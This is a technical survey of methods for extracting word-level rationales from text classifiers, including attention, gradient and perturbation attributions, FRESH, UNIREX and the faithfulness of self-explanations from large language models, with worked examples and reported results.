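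Evidence for the opposite label sometimes concerns the wrong aspect. For a beer with a positive appearance rating, the method selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence, but the second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth. In a test on hotel cleanliness, the selected words led people to guess the opposite sentiment 69% of the time, but the words often came from remarks about something other than cleanliness. A selector that must return evidence for every class will do so even when the text contains none.

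### Explaining the label or explaining the model

These methods are meant to find better reasons for the label, which may not be the reasons a particular classifier used. Liu, Deng and colleagues say that select-then-predict models explain the connection between a text and its label in the data, rather than a specific model's output. Chang and colleagues accept that a rationale based on a false correlation may still faithfully reflect the model's behaviour.

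In the punctuation experiment, for example, a comma was a bad reason to call a film good, but the 2016 model's predictions did depend on the added marks, and its accuracy fell when the marks were swapped between positive and negative reviews. A rationale that highlighted the comma was therefore a useful warning of that dependence.

INVRAT can legitimately leave out the comma because it trains a new predictor that doesn't receive it. The same rationale would be misleading as an explanation of the old classifier. In the manslaughter case, a defence lawyer might prefer a rationale that highlights the attempt to resuscitate the victim. But if the program predicted intentional homicide because of the word "died", the lawyer needs to see that word to challenge the prediction.

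## Extracting a rationale from a classifier that is already trained

A lawyer who wants to challenge a program's prediction needs a post hoc explanation, which doesn't change the program. Most post hoc methods give every word an attribution score and then use the scores to select a rationale. Both steps involve choices that can change which words the rationale includes.

### How the cut-off changes the rationale

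Suppose a classifier predicts a good rating for a beer's look from the sentence "Not a great beer but a lovely colour", and a scoring method gives its words these invented scores. A score is positive if the word raised the probability of a good rating and negative if the word lowered it.

| Not | a | great | beer | but | a | lovely | colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

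One common rule keeps the $k$ words with the highest scores. Another keeps the run of $k$ consecutive words with the highest total score. Some methods ignore the sign of a score, so the rationale can include words that counted against the prediction.

| Rule | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Two highest scores | great … lovely |
| Best run of two words | lovely colour |
| Three highest scores | great … lovely colour |
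| Three highest scores, ignoring the sign | Not … great … lovely |
| Best run of three words | a lovely colour |

A reader who sees "great" and "lovely" would think the classifier responds to any praise, whereas "lovely colour" suggests that it recognises remarks about the look of a beer. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the cut-off.

The scores don't determine how many words to keep. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) follows DeYoung and colleagues in keeping the average share of words that people highlighted, but rounds it to the nearest ten percent and uses 20% where there are no human highlights. This makes different methods comparable, but the length reflects how much people tended to highlight. Film reviews average 728 words and their share is 30%, so a classifier that relied on a single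 word would still get a rationale of about 218 words.

### Four ways to score a word

The most direct score for a word is the drop in the predicted class's probability when someone deletes it:

$$d_i = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus x_i)_j$$

This is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. Computing it for every word takes one pass through the model for the full text and another for each word, which is slow for long texts.

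Gradient times input is a cheaper approximation. With $e_i$ for the vector of word $i$, the score is

$$g_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)_j}{\partial e_i}$$

Multiplying the derivative by the whole vector estimates how much the probability would change if the vector shrank to zero, assuming a constant rate of change. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all words. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reports that in its experiments this approximation chose the same words for removal as deleting each word in turn.

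The rate of change often isn't constant, though. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, therefore averages the derivative over many points between the text and an uninformative baseline $b$, such as a sequence of padding symbols:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(b + \alpha(e - b))_j}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and each term requires a forward and a backward pass. If the sum is accurate, the word scores add up to the probability for the text minus the probability for the baseline.

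LIME, from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, needs no derivatives. It makes many perturbations of the text by leaving out random words, records the model's probability for each, and fits a surrogate model to the results. With $z^{(k)}$ for the mask of the $k$-th altered copy, the usual surrogate is a weighted linear regression:

$$\min_{w_0,\, w}\; \sum_k \pi_k \left( m(z^{(k)} \odot x)_j - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i^{(k)} \right)^2$$

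The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. The surrogate only has to fit the model near one text, so its coefficients provide little information about how the model classifies other texts.

These methods can give very different scores to the same words. Suppose a simple classifier adds 3 to a total for each of two compliments, then uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability. The probability is 0.998 with both compliments, 0.953 with one, and 0.5 with neither. The table gives the score of each compliment and the number of passes for a 500-word text. The pass counts for integrated gradients and LIME use the settings from a comparison of methods in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025).

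| Method | Score of each compliment | Passes for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.007 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Deletion of one word | 0.045 | 501 forward |
| Integrated gradients | 0.249 | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.249 | 50 forward |
| LIME, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.126 | 50 forward |

In the last row, the full text has a weight of 1, a copy without one compliment has 0.5, and the copy without either has 0.1. Gradient times input scores both compliments near zero because the probability is already so close to 1 that a small change in either hardly affects it. Deletion gives slightly higher scores, but the remaining compliment still keeps the probability high. Integrated gradients divides the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.998 between the two. The scores are all correct, since each method measures the effect of a different change,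 but a fixed threshold of 0.1 would keep both compliments in three rows and drop them in the other two.

Fifty passes, one per copy of the text, are too few for LIME to determine 500 separate coefficients, so the result depends on how the regression handles words whose effects can't be separated. In their comparison, Brinner and Zarrieß always blanked out several neighbouring words together, which makes the scores smoother but attributes some of a word's effect to its neighbours.

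Gradient methods return a number for every dimension of a word's vector, so the user must also choose how to combine these numbers into a single score. Adding them keeps the sign, whereas taking the length of the vector they form discards it. Brinner and Zarrieß tried both with integrated gradients on film reviews. Comprehensiveness, averaged over rationales of different lengths, was 0.528 with the sum and only 0.274 with the vector length.

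### Attention weights as scores

A classifier with attention already computes a positive weight for every word, so many researchers used these weights as attribution scores without further computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

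Jain and Wallace first compared how attention, gradients and deletion ranked the words of each text. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. On forum posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. On nearly all the datasets, deletion agreed less well with attention than with gradients. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to 0.65 on the film reviews. This supports their view that the disagreement starts when the encoder mixes information from different words.

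Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models without changing anything else. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, and the model's predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this probability by 0.006. A search for weights as different as possible from the original ones found a set that emphasised "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts, and these often differed from the original weights by nearly the maximum possible amount. The main exception was a diabetes dataset of hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights did affect the positive predictions, probably because a few words are very reliable signs of the disease.

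The arithmetic of a binary classifier shows how this can happen. With $\theta$ for the weights of the final layer, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The model thus takes an attention-weighted average of the numbers $s_t$, one per position. If the encoder has spread evidence for the negative class over the whole text, these numbers may be nearly equal, for instance −4.0, −4.6 and −5.0. Any set of attention weights then gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.018. Moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" has little effect because the vector at "was" already contains information about "waste".

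Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison of rankings but object to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest, so an outside search may choose weights that the model would never produce. The search also had a lot of freedom, since film reviews in the data have 179 words on average and it is easy to find different weights that average 179 numbers to the same result, especially when the search starts afresh for every text. Finally, they regard attention as *an* explanation and see no reason for it to be the only one.

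Wiegreffe and Pinter propose first checking whether a task needs attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. If a model does just as well with equal weights, shuffling its attention weights would be expected to change its predictions little. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when nobody deliberately alters them. The weights were quite stable on short film-review sentences, but varied so much on the negative diabetes cases that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace look less remarkable.

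In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a much simpler network, which processes each word independently of its neighbours. They compared weights from the trained recurrent model with equal weights, weights the simple network learned by itself, and adversarial weights. Arbitrary weights should not help the simple network.

| Weights given to the simple network (F1) | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
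|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights came from a fairer version of the search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while attending to different words. With $a$ for the new model and $b$ for the old one, the loss is

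$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions and KL the difference between the attention weights. Such models exist. On the film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.906 and differed from the original's predictions by only 0.014 on average, although its attention was clearly different. The differences in attention were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found by searching text by text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did not get different attention weights there.

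Jain and Wallace showed that a high attention weight in a recurrent classifier is weak evidence that the prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't overturn this. Their test with the simple network shows that trained attention tends to pick out words that are informative about the label, but the first network may not have used those words. They acknowledge that the existence of adversarial models should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. But their second model has its own encoder, so its attention could correctly describe a different way of reaching the same predictions. The second model is evidence against the first model's attention only if two models with the same predictions must reach them in the same way, which is doubtful.

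Attention may also fail to help the people who read it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other scores. They concluded from experiments with people that attention was still not a suitable way to increase users' trust and reliance. This result is about users and does not show which words a model used.

### Removing words until the prediction changes

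Scores for single words can miss the effect of words in combination, as the two compliments show. Input reduction searches for a small set of words that preserves the prediction. It scores each word, removes the lowest-scoring one, and repeats this on the shorter text for as long as the predicted class stays the same. The words that remain should be the important ones.

Feng and colleagues found that the words left after input reduction are often nonsense. In one example from the SQuAD dataset, a model has to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor. Input reduction left the paragraph intact and shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened SQuAD questions had 2.27 words on average. Feng and colleagues tried several orders of removing words to find questions this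 short. In SNLI, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words on average.

People's F1 on the SQuAD questions dropped from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the remnants instead. When they chose between a remnant and the same number of random words, they preferred the remnant only 53.7% of the time. By the definition of Lei and colleagues, however, "did" is an excellent rationale, because it is very short and the model gives the same answer from it.

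One explanation is that neural networks are overconfident on unusual inputs. Training did not push the model toward low confidence on one-word questions, so its confidence on them means little. The same problem affects every score based on altered texts, including the standard removal tests. Feng and colleagues rule out late overfitting as the cause, because models saved early in training behaved the same way.

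Another explanation is that the scores are unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step but became the least important after one low-scoring word was removed. A procedure that always discards the lowest-scoring word can therefore discard a word that was important one step earlier.

Sometimes the remnant does reveal something about the model. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the paragraph names two teams and two practice grounds. "Broncos" had the lowest score and was removed first, which made it impossible to tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues conclude that the score was accurate and the model was flawed, because it had answered correctly without relying much on the team's name.

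To reduce the problem, they trained the models further to be unsure about the remnants while still answering the normal examples correctly. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average SQuAD remnant grew to 4.97 words, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?". People's F1 on the remnants rose to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts had no such benefit. However, the improved remnants explain only the retrained model. The original model still answers confidently when the whole question is "did".

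Despite this weakness, *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction to look for the causes of errors in a classifier of sentiment toward particular aspects of a product. It exempted the words that name the aspect from removal. This prevents the worst remnants, but it also assumes that those words belong in the explanation.

### Optimising a mask for one text

Brinner and Zarrieß search for a subset with gradual changes instead of deletions. Their method, MaRC, uses the same two blended copies of a text $x$ as their single-transformer method, with mask values $\lambda$ and with padding symbols $b$ as the filler:

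$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda) b, \qquad \tilde{x}^c = (1 - \lambda) x + \lambda b$$

The second copy is called the complement. The mask values again come from strengths $w_i$ and widths $\sigma_i$, but here the classifier never changes. The program starts with a fresh mask for every text and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\log m(\tilde{x})_c + \log m(\tilde{x}^c)_c + \alpha_\lambda \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\Big]^2 - \alpha_\sigma \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

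The first term rewards sufficiency, because it is low when the classifier still assigns the blended text to class $c$. The second rewards comprehensiveness, because it falls as the complement contains less evidence for $c$. The remaining two terms keep the rationale compact. One favours a small average mask value, and the other favours wide influences, which produce phrases rather than scattered words.

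The choice of the probability $m$ affects which words count as evidence. If the classes compete for probability, the mask highlights words that favour $c$ over the others. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest scoring $c$ independently instead, so that the mask also includes words that point to several classes. In a news article about a football club's finances, the mask would then keep "club" as evidence for sport even if business articles use the word too.

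They tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that classified 96.5% of the test set correctly. The table includes Shapley value sampling, which adds the words of a text in a random order, records how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over 25 orders. F1 for words measures how much the selected words overlap with those highlighted by people. F1 for phrases counts a highlighted phrase as found only if its overlap with a selected phrase is more than half of the text the two cover together.

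| Method | F1, words | F1, phrases | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Deletion, five tokens at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 0.425 | 0.084 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

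MaRC agreed best with the human highlights, but Shapley value sampling did better on both removal scores, and much better on comprehensiveness. This is a little surprising, because MaRC directly optimises something close to these scores. MaRC's preference for phrases explains little of the gap. Removing the term that favours wide influences raised comprehensiveness only to 0.535 and lowered F1 for phrases to 0.091. Removing the complement term lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304, so searching for sufficiency alone leaves out much of the evidence.

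The agreement with human highlights should be interpreted with some caution. Brinner and Zarrieß used the human highlights of the other test reviews to decide how many words to keep from each review. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a user could not compute the cut-off from the classifier. They also chose MaRC's settings by judging which explanations looked coherent. All the text results come from one dataset. MaRC is also slow and can take two to three minutes on a single film review.

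### FRESH trains a new classifier on the extracted words

Every method so far requires evidence that the words it selects are the ones the existing classifier used. Jain and colleagues avoid this requirement by training another classifier. Their method, FRESH, has three stages.

1. A support model learns to classify the full texts, and any scoring method assigns scores to their words.
2. A selector cuts the scores into a snippet, either with a simple rule or with a network trained to imitate the rule.
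3. A predictor learns to classify from the snippets alone.

The snippet is a faithful explanation of the predictor, in the same limited sense as in other select-then-predict models, even if the scores from the first stage explain the support model poorly. Attention weights are therefore acceptable as scores. If the support model relies on "delicious" but its attention highlights the colour of the beer, the new predictor has to learn from the colour. The rationale then shows what the predictor used but misrepresents what the support model relied on. FRESH is therefore unsuitable for explaining decisions that the support model has already made.

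FRESH trains its stages separately, so it doesn't need REINFORCE or any other way of passing a learning signal through the selection. The table gives F1 on five datasets, using the better of the two cut-off rules for each scoring method. All models use versions of BERT.

| Model | SST (20%) | AG News (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
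| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2016 model | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The percentages are the share of the text that the predictor received. FRESH came close to the full-text model on film reviews and MultiRC but scored nine points lower on SST, where sentences average 17 words and a 20% rationale contains only three or four. Its results also varied much less between runs than the 2016 model's. With continuous snippets on SST, F1 over five runs ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 for FRESH with attention and from 0.49 to 0.83 for the 2016 model.

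The scoring method affects the results. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) got the best results with DeepLift, which compares a network's internal values with those for a neutral input, and with a scaled version of attention. With DeepLift on Yelp reviews, FRESH scored slightly higher than the full-text model (97.1 against 96.9). *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* found no clear relation across datasets between an attribution method's removal scores and how well FRESH works with that method.

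Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the snippets alone. People got 92% right with continuous snippets from FRESH, 84% with random continuous snippets of the same length, and 99% with the human highlights. On MultiRC, they got 69%, 65% and 87% right, respectively. FRESH's snippets were therefore only slightly more informative to people than random ones, at least on these tasks.

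Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't be used to explain why the selector chose a snippet. Training the stages separately removes the pressure to develop a code, but the selection can still carry information about the prediction, as Jacovi and Goldberg's test of the masks showed.

### UNIREX trains the classifier to fit its rationales

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from hiding most of the text. In their method, the classifier reads everything, and a second network, the selector, scores the words. The two train together on a combined loss:

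$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_{\text{plaus}}$ measures how far the selector's scores are from human highlights. The other two terms are versions of the removal tests. With $H_c$ for the classification loss on a text, $r$ for the top-scoring words and $\mu$ for a margin, the comprehensiveness term is

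$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-\mu,\; H_c(x) - H_c(x \setminus r)\big) + \mu$$

Suppose the margin is 1 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the full text. If deleting the rationale lowers this to 0.40, the loss is 0.19. If the probability drops only to 0.88, the loss is 0.98. Because of the margin, the loss stops falling once the deletion has lowered the probability far enough.

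The faithfulness terms can't train the selector directly, because picking the top-scoring words is a yes-or-no choice that gradients can't pass through. They change the classifier instead. In the standard version, the selector learns only from human highlights, and the classifier learns to depend on the words the selector picks. In another version, the two share an encoder, so the faithfulness terms also affect the selector indirectly. It is therefore only partly accurate to describe the selector as trained for both faithfulness and plausibility. In both versions, the rationale explains the jointly trained classifier, which differs from the one ordinary training would have produced.

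Chan and colleagues tried several sources of rationales on SST, which shows how far this adjustment can go.

| Source of the rationale | Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ordinary | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | trained to fit | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Random words | trained to fit | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Human highlights | trained to fit | 0.232 | 0.249 |
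| Words that people did not highlight | trained to fit | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Learned selector | trained to fit | 0.319 | 0.167 |

The learned selector did best on both scores, and accuracy stayed at 93.8%. But randomly chosen words scored higher on comprehensiveness in a classifier trained to fit them than integrated gradients did in an ordinary classifier. The classifier can't have learned which words would be chosen at random from a new sentence, so the training probably taught it, at least in part, to lose confidence whenever words are missing. A better removal score after such training is therefore weaker evidence that the rationale identifies the words that mattered.

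Across five datasets, Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 32.9% over the strongest earlier methods on a measure that combines faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. The measure scales each of these so that the best method in the comparison scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If every method's accuracy is between 93% and 94%, that one-point difference counts as much as a large difference in faithfulness, so the reported improvement depends heavily on which methods they compared.

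The gain in plausibility is clearer. On SST, agreement with human highlights rose from about 48 out of 100 with integrated gradients to 86 with the learned selector, and it remained high when only 0.5% of the training examples had human highlights. Five people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the rationales for 50 sentences matched the predicted sentiment. The learned selector's rationales averaged 3.96, and human highlights averaged 4.00.

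In a separate test, five people saw each sentence with its highlights and guessed what the model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with the learned selector and 81.2% with human highlights. Without highlights, their answers matched the true label, rather than a model's prediction, 92.0% of the time. The comparison therefore isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the highlights helped people anticipate the classifier.

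## Rationales that a language model quotes when asked

The post hoc methods described so far need either a classifier's gradients or many runs on altered texts. People can simply ask a large language model for a rationale if it follows written instructions. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation, or an extractive self-explanation if it consists of words from the input. Asking takes one more request and also works with commercial models whose internals are secret.

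### What the two requests contain

The first request contains the text $x$ and a classification question $q_c$, and the model generates a label $\hat{y}$. The second contains the text, the label and an instruction $q_e$ to list the words that decided it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, q_c), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid x, \hat{y}, q_e)$$

A program then finds the listed words $r$ in the text and marks them. If the model lists the words before it gives the label, the label depends on the list, so asking for an explanation can change the decision. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that self-explanations are faithful.

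*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights. "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" contradicts "There are ten children playing", and people highlighted "Five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten". The smaller Llama-3-8B listed "children" and "playing", omitting both of the numbers that create the contradiction. Because "children" occurs in both sentences, neither list shows which occurrence it refers to.

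Some lists can't be used as they stand. Fayyaz and colleagues report that models can return the wrong number of words, or words that can't be highlighted or deleted because they are not in the input. A second request may also produce a different list, because language models usually choose each output word at random, according to its probability. Always taking the most probable word, as Fayyaz and colleagues did, makes the list repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate.

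The wording of the prompt also affects how well the quoted rationales match human highlights. When the prompt specified how many words people had highlighted, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 against those highlights rose from 29.5 to 43.2 on FEVER, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 46.5 to 60.0 on short biographies of medical staff, where the task is to name the profession. Part of this gain comes from length alone, since a list of the right length usually has a better F1.

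### Listing words for a decision the model did not make

The list need not depend on the calculation that produced the label. If both requests are in one conversation, the model can access vectors it computed while classifying, so some information about the decision may reach the list. But the model could answer the request equally well by listing the words that any competent reader would pick for that label.

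A language model can quote fairly sensible reasons for a label that it would not choose itself. Fayyaz and colleagues gave each model the correct label and asked which words supported it, even if the model would have chosen another label, and then compared the lists with human highlights. Three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B) classified only 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI examples correctly, which is about the accuracy of guessing among three classes. Yet their lists for the correct labels had an F1 of 40 to 46 against the human highlights, compared with 26.5 for random words.

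*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the features behind an answer often differ from those the explanation emphasises.

### Classifying the text again without the listed words

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, test explanations by giving an edited text back to the model that produced them. They call this a self-consistency check, and it needs only the model's answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach and describes three kinds of explanation that it can test:

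- The model lists the important words. Removing them should have a substantial effect on the prediction.
- The model returns the text with the important words blanked out and the rest unchanged.
- The model rewrites the text so that the prediction should change. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it fails if the model assigns the old label to the new text.

Madsen and colleagues found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depends on the kind of explanation, the model and the task. For sentiment classification, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

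Fayyaz and colleagues object that this study excluded misclassified examples, which can make up more than half of a dataset. People may need explanations most for these examples.

### Evidence that quoted words matter

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (2024), Brandl and Eberle studied the words that models quoted to support their answers in two classification tasks, without training the models on either. Their expanded version, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2026), added a third task. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, it used Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models first classified each text and, only if they were correct, then had to extract the words that supported their answer.

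The first task was to judge the sentiment of short sentences in English, Danish and Italian. The second was to find signs of forced labour in news articles, which averaged 945 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 21 for the sentiment sentences. The third was to check climate claims against evidence, and Brandl and Eberle collected new human highlights for this task.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With $p_o$ for the share of words on which two selections agree and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

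$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a model each mark 4 of 20 words and have 2 in common. They agree on these 2 and on the 14 words that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.80. By chance they would agree on $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ of the words, so kappa is 0.375. The table gives the range over the four models.

| Task | Classification F1 | Kappa with human highlights |
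|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.98–1.00 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Sentiment, Danish and Italian | 0.84–1.00 | 0.31–0.33 |
| Forced labour: vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

The models' quotations agreed more with the human highlights where explicit keywords such as "hours" indicated the answer. Good classification did not ensure high agreement. The models classified Italian sentences almost perfectly, but their quotations matched the highlights less well than in English.

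For the removal test, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step and measured how quickly the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative shrank. They compared the words the model quoted with human highlights, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Masking the first 5% to 10% of tokens had the largest effect when the tokens came from the model's own quotation. LRP had the next largest effect among the model-based methods, ahead of gradient times input.

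The attribution methods often gave high scores to tokens that mean little to a reader, such as the start-of-text marker, web addresses and dates. These tokens may matter to the computation. But the start marker is the same in every text, so it may support both answers about equally, in which case masking it would barely change the gap between them.

The way the words were ranked also gave the quotations an advantage. Quoted words come unranked, so *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* ranks them with a greedy search for the words whose removal most lowers the prediction's probability. It ranks the words from an attribution method by that method's scores. Suppose a model quotes three words, and removing each one alone lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.30 and 0.10. The search removes the second word first. An attribution method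 that selects the same three words but scores the first one highest would start with a drop of only 0.02.

The comparison between quotations and human highlights is fairer, because both went through the same search. The result supports the claim that a quotation often *contains* a small set of words that the prediction depends on. It is weaker evidence that the whole quotation is faithful, or that quotations are better than attribution scores. A fair comparison with attribution scores would require the search to also rank the words that the attribution methods selected.

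### Evidence that attribution is more faithful

Fayyaz and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They asked each model for as many words as people had highlighted, masked the words it returned, and counted how often the predicted label changed. They did the same with words selected by attention weights, gradients, and gradient times input. They tested every example, including those the models got wrong. They then trained the three open models on the classification tasks and repeated the test.

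The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed. "Attribution" is the best of the three scoring methods in each row.

| Task and model | Quoted | Attribution | Random | Human | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, untrained: Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI, untrained: Llama-2-7b | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI, untrained: Llama-3-8B | 15.3 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 79.0 |
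| e-SNLI, trained: Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| e-SNLI, trained: Llama-2-7b | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI, trained: Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| Biographies, untrained: Mistral-7B | 19.3 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| Biographies, untrained: Llama-2-7b | 20.6 | 37.4 | 15.9 | 50.5 | 71.0 |
| Biographies, untrained: Llama-3-8B | 36.9 | 28.8 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 67.6 |

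The first two rows show a serious problem with testing untrained models. Masking every word of the input never changed the answer of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7b on e-SNLI, so no rationale could have scored well. Llama-2-7b, for example, answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. Fayyaz and colleagues think such fixed answers explain why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

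After training, the best attribution method beat the quotations for every model and dataset, including FEVER, but not every method did. With the trained Llama-3-8B on the biographies, masking the quoted words changed 16.1% of the predictions, compared with 15.2% for words selected using gradients and 10.7% for words selected using attention.

The quotations from the trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did worse on e-SNLI than random words, probably in part because fewer words were masked when a list was too short or contained words from outside the text. Training on the labels may also have damaged the models' ability to list words. For Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, agreement between the quotations and human highlights fell from 43.1 to 30.0 during training, not far above the 26.5 for random words, while agreement for gradient times input rose from 44.6 to 49.2. The low scores are good evidence against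 asking a specially trained classifier to explain itself, but weaker evidence about a model used without such training.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The last group of rows in the table is the closest to Brandl and Eberle's condition, because the untrained models already classified 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly. In these rows, quotations from Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three models, beat every attribution method, which is the opposite of the result for the two older models. Brandl and Eberle used even newer models, which suggests that better models account for part of the disagreement. However, the dataset has only about a hundred biographies, so a lead of eight points is only eight or nine biographies.

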